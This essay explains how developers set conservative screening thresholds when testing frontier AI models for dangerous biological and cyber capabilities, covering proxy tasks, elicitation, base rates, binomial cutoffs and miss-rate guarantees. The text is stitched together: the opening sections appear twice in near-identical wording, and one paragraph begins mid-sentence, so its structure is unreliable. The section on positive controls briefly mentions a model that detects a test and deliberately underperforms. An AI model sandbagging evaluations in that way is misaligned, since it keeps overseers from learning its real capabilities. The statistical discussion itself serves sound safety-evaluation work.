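# Conservative thresholds in screening AI models for dangerous capabilities

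## What a screening threshold is and what it can get wrong

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, for example by making a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure. A screening threshold is the result on such a test at which a developer or regulator studies the model more closely or adds safeguards. The practice dates from late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published early company policies of this kind. More than a dozen developers had followed by mid-2025, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both companies belong. Developers often set the threshold low because a needless investigation does far less harm than the release of a dangerous model.

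A developer might test a newly trained model on 100 tasks that stand in for steps towards a biological weapon, such as finding the mistake in a failed virology protocol, planning a cloning experiment, or working out which materials a procedure needs. If the model completes 62 of them, the developer needs more than that score to decide whether to add safeguards. The decision also depends on how scores on these tasks relate to real-world danger, and on the consequences of adding unnecessary safeguards or leaving out necessary ones.

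### Danger, warning and score

People use "threshold" to mean a level of danger in the world, a warning level below that, or a score on a test. Separate names help distinguish them.

The capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without added safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that most published company policies use some version of the same threshold for biology, which a model reaches when it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use. That extra help is called uplift. The definition contains no score, and "significantly" has no agreed meaning, so developers have to use judgment. The definition also excludes many capabilities that look alarming. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation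 for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm.

The alert threshold is a lower level of ability, which the developer picks to get a warning before a model becomes dangerous. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places its alert thresholds slightly below its capability thresholds, in case a model reaches a capability threshold before the next round of testing. Google calls this gap a "safety buffer".

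The cutoff is the score at which a particular test flags a model, say 60 out of 100. It applies only to that test, so a developer who swaps in harder tasks has to change the cutoff even though the danger is the same.

In Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one version of a cybersecurity test but completed none of the 13 in a newer version from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the capability threshold. A reader who saw only one of the scores might have overestimated or underestimated how dangerous the model was.

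### What a threshold can measure

Ability is one of several things a developer could base a threshold on. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares four options.

- **Compute thresholds** count the computation that went into training. They are easy to check, and a developer can apply one before running a single test. But better methods can produce a risky model with less computation, and many large models have only benign abilities, so the Forum recommends compute as a first filter at best.
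- **Risk thresholds** state the probability and size of harm that society will accept. Aviation regulators do this when they limit the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It is the most direct approach and the hardest to carry out for AI, which lacks the failure records that aviation has.
- **Capability thresholds** name an ability. They say less about harm than a risk estimate would, but developers can test for them.
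- **Outcome thresholds** start from a harmful result and a scenario leading to it, and ask whether the model would make that scenario possible.

Capability thresholds have prevailed so far, mostly because they are a workable compromise. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found them in nine company policies. But someone still has to argue from what a model can do to what harm it might cause, which is hard.

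### Proxy tasks and elicitation

Developers use proxy tasks to test whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon, because having novices try to make a real one would be illegal and dangerous. Proxy tasks are harmless exercises that require some of the same skills. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of biology novices, used eight sets of them, ranging from multiple-choice questions to long coding assignments. Other proxy tasks are done at a laboratory bench, and OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) mentions studies of how well novices do on them.

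The best public evidence on how good the proxies are in biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had the internet, and the other half also had leading AI models. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without it. Yet leading models were by then outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

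So a model could score high on the 100 tasks and still give little practical help. I would not take the trial as reassurance about today's models, which are much stronger than those of mid-2025. Even the older models gave some help, since the group with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

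## What a screening threshold is and what it can get wrong

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, for example by making a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure. A screening threshold is the test result at which a developer or regulator studies the model more closely or adds safeguards. The practice dates from late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published early policies of this kind. More than a dozen developers had followed by mid-2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body to which both companies belong. Developers often set the threshold low on purpose, because a needless investigation does far less harm than releasing a dangerous model.

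A developer might test a newly trained model on 100 tasks that stand in for steps towards a biological weapon, such as finding the mistake in a failed virology protocol, planning a cloning experiment or working out which materials a procedure needs. If the model completes 62 of them, that score alone isn't enough to decide whether to add safeguards. The developer also needs to consider how scores on these tasks relate to danger in the world, and how bad it would be to add safeguards that aren't needed or to leave out ones that are.

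### Danger, warning and score

"Threshold" can mean a level of danger in the world, a warning level below that, or a score on a test, so it helps to give each its own name.

The capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without added safeguards. For biology, company policies tend to use some version of the threshold described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). A model reaches it if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use. This extra help is usually called uplift. The definition contains no score, and "significantly" has no agreed meaning, so developers have to use judgment. The definition also excludes many abilities that look alarming. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*,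 from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm.

The alert threshold is a level of ability that the developer sets below the dangerous level, to get a warning before a model reaches that level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places alert thresholds slightly below capability thresholds, because a model might reach a capability threshold before the next round of testing. Google calls this safety margin a "safety buffer".

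The cutoff is the score at which a particular test flags a model, say 60 out of 100. Because the cutoff is specific to that test, a developer that switches to harder tasks has to adjust it, even though the danger is the same.

According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one version of a cybersecurity test, but none of the 13 in a newer version from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the capability threshold. A reader who saw only one of these scores might have expected a dangerous model or a harmless one, depending on which version it came from.

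### What a threshold can measure

The simplest alternative to basing a threshold on ability is to base it on compute, the amount of computation used in training. Compute is easy to check, and a developer can apply the threshold before testing the model. But better methods can produce a risky model with less compute, and many large models have only benign abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore recommends compute as a first filter at best.

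At the other extreme, a risk threshold sets the probability and size of harm that society will accept. Aviation regulators use one when they limit the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. This kind of threshold ties decisions most directly to harm, but AI lacks the failure records and well-understood failure modes that aviation has.

Capability thresholds fall between the two. They indicate less about harm than a risk estimate would, but developers can test whether a model reaches them, and they have been the most common choice so far. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found them in nine company policies. Some developers, including Meta, start instead with a harmful outcome and a scenario that leads to it, then ask whether the model would make that scenario possible. With either approach, someone still has to argue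 from the model's test results to what would happen outside the test.

### Proxy tasks and elicitation

Directly testing whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon would be dangerous and illegal, so developers use proxy tasks, which are harmless exercises that require some of the same skills. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of people new to biology, used eight sets of proxy tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to long coding assignments. Other proxy tasks involve laboratory work. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) mentions research on how well novices perform harmless tasks in the laboratory.

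Written tests may be poor proxies for how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Yet leading models were already outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

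So a model could score high on the 100 tasks and still give little practical help. The trial is weak reassurance about today's models, which are much stronger than those of mid-2025. Even the mid-2025 models may have helped a little, since the group with AI did better on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

A score can also be too low. If the model refused to attempt 20 of the 100 tasks because of its safety training, its score of 62 understates what a determined user could get it to do. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance, for instance by testing a version that rarely refuses, giving it tools, or letting it reason for longer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) suggests matching that effort to what realistic adversaries could manage and leaving some room for techniques that people discover after release.

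Testers observe only the capabilities they manage to elicit. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this problem. It places danger on a single scale and assumes that tests detect it at a constant rate *r* per unit of that scale. The chance of missing an AI system that is a distance *d* past a threshold is then e^(−*rd*). At *d* = 0 this equals 1, so the tests always miss a system that has only just reached the threshold. The chance of a miss falls to 5% only when the system is about 3/*r* units past it. This is a good reason to put an alert threshold below the capability threshold, even for someone who isn't especially cautious. However, the mathematical model leaves out the false alarms that real screens can produce, because it assumes that a test for a danger the system lacks always comes back negative.

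### Screening and confirmation

A screening test is a cheap or early test used to decide which models need a closer look. The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment, which developers can use in sequence. A relative capability assessment compares the new model's scores with those of a model already judged safe, mostly through automated tests, and takes days. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can do the specific tasks that experts think hold attackers back, and usually takes up to a couple of weeks. In a threat simulation, people or the model itself act out a large part of an attack with safe substitutes. Hong and colleagues' trial resembles a threat simulation, and few developers could repeat it for every release.

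The order matters because later tests can correct only the screen's false alarms. If the screen flags a harmless model, closer study can clear it, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The model reached Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google at first could not rule out that it had also reached the capability threshold, but later concluded that it had not. If the screen passes a dangerous model, however, the closer study may never take place. Many false alarms are therefore acceptable, as long as someone has time to investigate them.

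In early 2024, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* presented a test of biological assistance as a possible "tripwire" for further testing. In the test, 50 biology experts and 50 students attempted written tasks with or without GPT-4. Access to the model raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI acknowledged that nobody knew how large a gain would signal a meaningful increase in risk, so it did not know where to set the threshold.

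### The four outcomes

A screen can make two kinds of mistakes. A miss is a dangerous model, meaning one past the capability threshold, that the screen passes. A false alarm is a harmless model that it flags. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the screen flags, and specificity is the share of harmless models that it passes.

Suppose a developer screens 1,000 model versions over several years, counting small models, updates and snapshots from the middle of training. Twenty of them are dangerous. With a cutoff of 60 tasks out of 100, the screen has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. (All these figures are invented.)

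| | Dangerous (20) | Harmless (980) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 98 false alarms | 117 |
| Passed | 1 miss | 882 | 883 |

Only 19 of the 117 flagged models are dangerous, or about 16%, even though the test is fairly accurate. The share is this low because of the base rate, the share of dangerous models among all those tested. Harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging just 10% of them produces 98 false alarms. A pass is much more reliable here than a flag, since only 1 of the 883 passed models is dangerous.

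If the same screen is applied to 1,000 models, half of them dangerous, it flags 475 dangerous models and 50 harmless ones, so about 90% of its flags are correct. But 25 of the 475 models it passes are dangerous.

so roughly one pass in twenty is now a miss, where before it was one in 883. The test hasn't changed at all. For the newest and largest models, the second population may be the more realistic one: Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on a Google model of autumn 2026, notes that Google's own safety assessment could not rule out various thresholds.

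### What "95%" can mean

When a developer writes "95%" beside a cutoff, that figure could be the probability of at least three things.

It could be the chance that the screen flags a dangerous model, which is the sensitivity, or the chance that a flagged model is dangerous. In the first population above, these are 95% and 16%. The 16% is an average over all flagged models, and a model that scores 62, just over the cutoff, is probably less likely to be dangerous than one that scores 97. Sensitivity can stay the same when the mix of models changes, but the chance that a flagged model is dangerous was 16% in the first population and 90% in the second.

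The 95% could also be the confidence attached to an estimate of either. Suppose the developer tested the screen on 20 models known to be dangerous, and it flagged 19. The estimated sensitivity is 95%, but with so few cases, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true sensitivity is above about 78%. If the screen had flagged 190 out of 200, the estimate would be the same, but the lower bound would rise to about 92%. No AI developer has 200 known dangerous models to test. The Frontier Model Forum observes that numerical risk estimates for AI, where they exist, often come from experts rather than historical data.

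It is easy to mix up these meanings in published results. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical laboratory task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The 95% refers to uncertainty about the size of the effect, not the chance that a model is dangerous. Sometimes the confidence has no number, as when Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) rules out the capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks "with reasonable confidence".

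### Conservatism, uncertainty and error

A conservative threshold is one deliberately set to allow more false alarms so that the screen misses fewer dangerous models. Suppose the developer in the first example lowers its cutoff from 60 to 50. The screen now flags all 20 dangerous models, one more than before, but also 196 harmless ones, 98 more than before. The change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 98 times as harmful as a false alarm. The Frontier Model Forum argues for sending too many models on to further assessment rather than too few, because overlooking a harmful capability has worse consequences than an extra test.

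Uncertainty is different because it doesn't lean either way. One developer could look at Hong and colleagues' interval and conclude that the trial found no significant effect, so the model may pass. Another could conclude that the trial did not exclude a gain of two and a half times, so the model needs safeguards. Both have the same data and are equally unsure, but only the second is being conservative. Google takes the second approach when it treats a model as being at a capability threshold unless it can show otherwise. Showing otherwise is called a rule-out.

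Measurement errors can bias a screen towards false alarms or misses without anyone intending it. If test questions leaked into the training data, the model's score will be too high and the screen will raise extra false alarms. From outside, this looks the same as a cautious threshold, but the effect disappears when the model is tested on new questions. Weak elicitation makes misses more likely and can cancel out a safety margin without the developer noticing. If the developer lowers its cutoff by 10 points for safety but poor elicitation hides 15 points of the model's ability, the screen is more lenient than the original cutoff would have been with good elicitation.

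## Setting the cutoff from a stated probability

A developer that wants a 95% chance of flagging a dangerous model can calculate the cutoff once it has decided what level of capability counts as dangerous. The calculation is short, and most of the difficulty is in justifying its inputs.

### From a probability to a score

Suppose experts judge that a model becomes dangerous at a true success rate of 50% on tasks like the 100 in the test. The true rate is the share the model would solve of an unlimited supply of such tasks. The test includes only a sample of them, so a model with a true rate of exactly 50% might score 44 on one set of 100 tasks and 57 on another. If the tasks are independent, meaning that success on one doesn't change the chance of success on any other, the score follows the binomial distribution. The chance that this model gets exactly *k* correct answers is C(100, *k*) ×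 0.5^100, where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* tasks out of 100.

The developer adds up these chances to find the highest cutoff that such a model would reach at least 95% of the time. The model reaches 42 or more with 95.6% probability and 43 or more with 93.3% probability, so the cutoff is 42. A cutoff of 50, which might look more natural, would miss the same model 46% of the time.

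The 95% applies to a model that has only just become dangerous, which is the hardest kind to catch. A model with a true rate of 60% will almost never score below 42. Among models that are not dangerous, the screen flags one with a true rate of 45% about 76% of the time, one at 40% about 38% of the time, and one at 30% less than 1% of the time. Most false alarms therefore come from models fairly close to dangerous.

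With more tasks, the developer can move the cutoff closer to 50% and raise fewer false alarms.

| Tasks | Cutoff | Chance of flagging a model at 50% | Chance of flagging a model at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 (32%) | 98% | 85% |
| 100 | 42 (42%) | 96% | 38% |
| 400 | 184 (46%) | 95% | 1% |

The gap between 42 and 50 allows only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for weak elicitation or a wrong judgment of where danger begins.

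### Tasks that come in families

Test writers often produce tasks in families, for example ten questions about one laboratory protocol. A model that understands the protocol will probably get most of them right, so they provide less information than ten unrelated questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the standard correction, which divides the number of tasks by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of a family and *ρ* is the correlation between answers within it.

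If 100 tasks fall into ten families of ten, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, they give about as much information as 53 independent tasks. With a cutoff of 42, the chance of flagging a model with a true success rate of 50% drops from 96% to roughly 89%. To get back to 95%, the developer has to lower the cutoff to about 39, and the screen then flags a model with a true success rate of 40% about 59% of the time.

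Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. Kaur discusses Anthropic's published results for Claude 2, which gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The model answered each prompt five times, but Anthropic counted prompts, not responses. The result gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such a response. It doesn't give the share of all 1,640 responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

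Developers also report intervals for a model's true rate, but the usual method is unreliable for small tests. It takes the score plus or minus about two standard errors, which relies on the central limit theorem, a result about large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small test results with known true rates. At 100 questions, the method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The method is also bad for ruling out a capability, because the interval shrinks to a single point at zero when a model gets every question wrong. A model that fails all of 20 tasks then looks certain to have no ability.

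The exact binomial interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval, avoids this by using the binomial distribution itself. It contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level, provided the tasks are independent and have the same chance of success. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide and prefer either Wilson's approximate interval or a Bayesian one, which starts from a spread of plausible rates and updates it with the results. For a screen, though, the extra width is tolerable because it makes a model harder to rule out. When the simulated questions were clustered, only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters gave intervals of the right width at every sample size.

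Several papers build on this kind of model. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses one to estimate how much a system's score varies with the wording of the prompt when there are few trials. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) presents software that keeps testing until the interval is narrow enough. But a screen needs an interval that doesn't straddle the cutoff, so even a wide one is enough if it lies entirely above. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) offers a non-Bayesian toolkit for small tests but acknowledges that Bayesian methods have advantages there. It also leaves open whether people would take notice of well-calibrated intervals.

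### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

So far the 95% has come from nowhere. One way to justify a number is to start from the costs of the two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, given its score. Passing the model has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FA, where C_miss is the cost of a miss and C_FA the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper whenever

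*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

Elkan (2001) set out this rule for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should flag any model with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the cutoff is 1%.

Elkan warns that all the costs must be measured from the same baseline. A flagged model gets the closer study whether or not it turns out to be dangerous, so C_miss should be the harm from releasing a dangerous model minus the cost of that study. The correction is negligible when the harm is catastrophic, but it can matter if the study delays release by many months.

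Doctors use the rule in reverse to infer from a person's choices how bad that person considers one error relative to the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) describes a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, a developer that adds safeguards only when a model is more likely than not to be dangerous treats releasing a dangerous model without them as no worse than adding safeguards unnecessarily.

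The 5% in the cost rule is the probability that a model is dangerous given its score, not a miss rate. Suppose for simplicity that every dangerous model has a true success rate of 50% and every harmless one has a rate of 40%. Each correct answer then multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. If 2% of models are dangerous, the probability of danger passes 5% at a score of 48. If half are dangerous, it passes 5% at 38.

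So the cutoff moves by ten tasks, even though the rule still treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. With the cutoff at 48, the screen misses 31% of dangerous models. The rule allows this because dangerous models are so rare in that population that catching more of them would mean too many false alarms. Anyone who finds that miss rate unacceptable probably thinks a miss is much more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

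Elkan's formula for updating the probabilities when the base rate changes assumes that dangerous and harmless models each score as they did before. The cutoff rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out that a fixed cost threshold guarantees no particular error rate if the probabilities are overconfident.

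The relative harm of an unsafe release and a delay can also determine how much testing to demand. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator thinks a model is as likely to be unsafe as acceptable, and considers an unsafe release 100 times worse than a delay. The test then has to cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model gives harmful output on 1 prompt in 100 and an acceptable one on 1 in 200, this takes 915 prompts with no harmful output. If the rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, it takes 92,097. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 items, so a clean result on any of them is decent evidence about common harms but very weak evidence about rare ones.

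### Capping the miss rate

Neyman–Pearson classification doesn't require the developer to know the base rate or to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The developer caps the miss rate, say at 5%, and then chooses the cutoff that gives the fewest false alarms within that cap. The cutoff of 42 was a simple case, which relied on the binomial formula and a judgment that danger begins at 50%. Without such a judgment, the developer has to test some dangerous models to learn how they score.

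The obvious method, placing the cutoff so that no more than 5% of a sample of known dangerous models score below it, often fails to keep the true miss rate under 5%, because the sample is about as likely to understate a cutoff's miss rate as to overstate it. When Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tried the equivalent on 1,000 simulated datasets in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, only about half of the resulting cutoffs kept the true miss rate under 5%.

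Their remedy also limits the probability of exceeding the cap to 5%. The developer sets aside some dangerous cases that weren't used to build the test, sorts them by score, and sets the cutoff low enough to meet this limit. This takes at least 59 cases. With exactly 59, the cutoff must be the lowest score among them, and with 93 it can be the second lowest. More cases allow a higher cutoff, which reduces false alarms while keeping the same protection against misses.

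One of the paper's real examples shows how weak a guarantee a few dozen cases can support. It used historical data to predict the onset of mass killings by governments. Of 6,365 observations from more than 50 years, only 60 preceded a mass killing. The best of three methods could keep the miss rate under about 20%, with 90% confidence, if analysts would tolerate a false alarm rate of up to 40%.

For AI models, a cap on misses looks easier to defend than the cost rule, because nobody knows the base rate and it probably rises with each generation. However, someone still has to choose a cap of 5% over 1% or 10%, and the only sensible grounds for doing so are how bad a miss would be and how many false alarms the developer can investigate.

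### How many dangerous cases a guarantee needs

The number 59 comes from a short calculation. Suppose a screen flags every one of *n* known dangerous models. If its true miss rate were *q*, and the cases were independent, the chance of such a perfect record would be (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect in question.

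| Known dangerous models, all flagged | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 19 | 15% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A screen that catches all ten dangerous models in a test could therefore still miss a quarter of dangerous models in future. It would have to catch all of at least 59 to give 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of dangerous models. Nuclear engineers apply the same standard to accident simulations, where they call it the 95/95 criterion and get the 59 from Wilks's formula. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) lists the sample sizes that the formula requires, including 299 to cover 99% of cases with the same confidence.

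If the screen has missed some of the known cases, the upper bound on its miss rate comes from the exact binomial interval. This bound is the highest miss rate at which a record at least this good would still occur 5% of the time. In the earlier example, 19 flags out of 20 gave an upper bound of about 22% on the miss rate, which is a lower bound of about 78% on sensitivity.

Pál and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object that someone who repeats a 95/95 analysis has a considerable chance of getting a more extreme limit. For a screen set at the lowest of 59 scores, that chance is one half, because the lowest of all 118 scores is equally likely to be in either batch. The guarantee concerns how often the procedure works over many uses, so this doesn't refute it, but it is a reason not to treat the cutoff as a precise boundary. A developer that draws several batches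 and keeps the most convenient one has no guarantee.

The formula also assumes that the dangerous models are independent, which AI models rarely are, because developers often produce many versions of one underlying model. Suppose the calibration set consists of 60 versions from six model families, and the screen's results have a correlation of 0.5 within each family. With Kaur's correction, the 60 versions count as about 11 independent cases, and the bound on the miss rate rises from under 5% to about 24%. Kaur calls this use of the correction a rough approximation, but there is no doubt that the bound rises.

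Conformal risk control requires fewer cases because it promises less. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, present it as a way to limit the average of any loss that can only shrink as a system becomes more cautious. Misses qualify, since lowering a cutoff never creates a new one. Applied to a screen, the method picks the highest cutoff for which

(misses among the *n* known cases + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ 5%.

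With no misses, 19 dangerous models are enough to limit the chance of missing the next one to 1 in 20. If the developer sets the cutoff at the lowest of the 19 scores, the screen misses the next dangerous model only when that model scores below all of them. If the 20 models are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new one has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring lowest.

That 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 models the developer might have drawn. A developer who draws one set has about a 38% chance of getting a cutoff whose true miss rate is above 5%. The 59-case method reduces this chance to 5%. A company that will set its cutoff once and rely on it for a year has good reason to want this stronger guarantee.

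The method works when its assumptions hold. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 gut images to calibrate a system for finding growths, aiming to miss no more than 10% of the affected area on average. On 781 other images from the same pool, it missed 9.87%. But a developer's next model is newer than every model in the calibration set, and usually more capable, so the exchangeability assumption fails. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), which extends the method to rare extreme losses, keeps the same assumption. Other versions are designed for data that drift over time.

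### The missing cases

Any method that learns a miss rate from examples needs confirmed dangerous models, and hardly any exist. Models that developers treat as dangerous are not reliable replacements, because a company may treat a model as past the capability threshold only because it couldn't rule this out. Also, if a model counts as dangerous because it scored high on a test, that test will appear to catch every dangerous model. Developers therefore have to use substitutes, each of which supplies only part of the information that confirmed examples would provide.

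The most common substitute is the score of human experts. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, suggests cutoffs well below expert scores. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, its reference scores from 2024 are 79% for human experts and 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview. Expert scores are easy to obtain and explain, but they have no known relation to the probability of harm. High written scores didn't lead to much practical help in Hong and colleagues' trial, so a cutoff below expert level could raise many false alarms. It could also miss a dangerous model that is good at the only two or three steps where a novice might need help, but mediocre at everything else. Expert scores can't be used to determine which error is more likely.

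Human uplift trials measure something much closer to the danger. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio, the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. Because missing a dangerous uplift is worse than raising a false alarm, they want trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying uplift, such as a fivefold increase. They also want researchers who find no significant effect to test separately whether the effect is small enough to be safe, which is harder to show.

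Meeting those standards requires a large trial. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 6.6% of the people without AI completed the core tasks. A trial of that size would almost always detect a fivefold increase in that rate, but it would detect a doubling only a little over a quarter of the time. Detecting a doubling 95% of the time would take more than 500 people in each group. Even then, the developer would have only one result for one model, based on proxy tasks.

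Vaccaro and colleagues propose fitting a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, so that a developer needs a new human trial only for spot checks or when the prediction is high. This is the right kind of calibration, since it ties an easily obtained score to a measured effect on people. However, the formula needs a separate coefficient for each benchmark, and each trial adds only one model to the data. There are probably too few good trials to fit it, since Vaccaro and colleagues report that existing studies suffer from small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods.

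A developer can also make its own dangerous cases by training a model to have the tested ability and checking whether the test detects it. Kaur calls such a model a positive control and shows why a test result is hard to interpret without one. Suppose a team can draw harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails on a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the team instead succeeds with 85% of acceptable models, the same failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build positive controls, but almost none publish how often their tests catch them.

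Publishing those rates would be the easiest improvement on this list. It would expose tests that miss even models trained to fail them. It wouldn't establish 95% sensitivity, because these models are often variants of a single original and may show an ability more plainly than a model that picked it up from general training. A model that detects the test and underperforms would also make the control misleading.

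Some of the numbers, including the base rate and the point where danger begins, can come only from expert judgment. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a report in which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, found that experts disagree widely about how much AI adds to biological risk. Under the cost rule, an expert who thinks 2% of new models are dangerous would set the cutoff at 48, and one who thinks half of them are would set it at 38, even if they agreed on everything else.

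All of these substitutes provide far less evidence than 59 independent dangerous models would. An AI developer that attaches 95% to a cutoff can usually support, at most, a statement about chance variation in the score, given an expert judgment about where danger begins. That is a much weaker claim than a measured sensitivity of 95%, but the calculation is still worth doing because it prevents errors such as putting the cutoff at 50.

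### Cheap tests first

Barrett and colleagues put the idea of running cheap benchmarks before deep tests into the title of a 2024 paper, *Benchmark Early and Red Team Often*. (Red-teaming means having people attack or misuse a system deliberately to find out what it can be made to do.)

METR's template turns this order into a procedure. A developer may skip the full evaluation only if its model scores below the cutoff on every benchmark in two sets, one for general ability and one for dangerous skills, and has no special training on chemical or biological data. Otherwise, the developer must run the full evaluation, then repeat it at least every six months and for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it evaluated. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computation. The template leaves the benchmark cutoffs blank for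 the developer to fill in and does not tie them to a stated probability.

Flagging a model when it reaches the cutoff on any one benchmark makes misses rarer but false alarms more common. If two benchmarks each miss 5% of dangerous models and falsely flag 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent, using both lowers the miss rate to 0.25% and raises the false alarm rate to 19%. But the errors may well not be independent. If poor elicitation lowers a model's score on both benchmarks at once, they could miss the same models. The combined miss rate could then be as high as 5%, in which case the second benchmark would add false alarms without reducing misses.

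Requiring a model to fail both the cheap test and the deep test before the developer adds safeguards reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous models. Suppose each test would flag 95% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the two tests together flag 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of dangerous models and 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, of harmless ones. In the earlier population of 1,000 models, 20 of them dangerous, the expected number of harmless models that end up with safeguards falls from 98 to about 10, while the expected number of dangerous models missed rises from one to about two.

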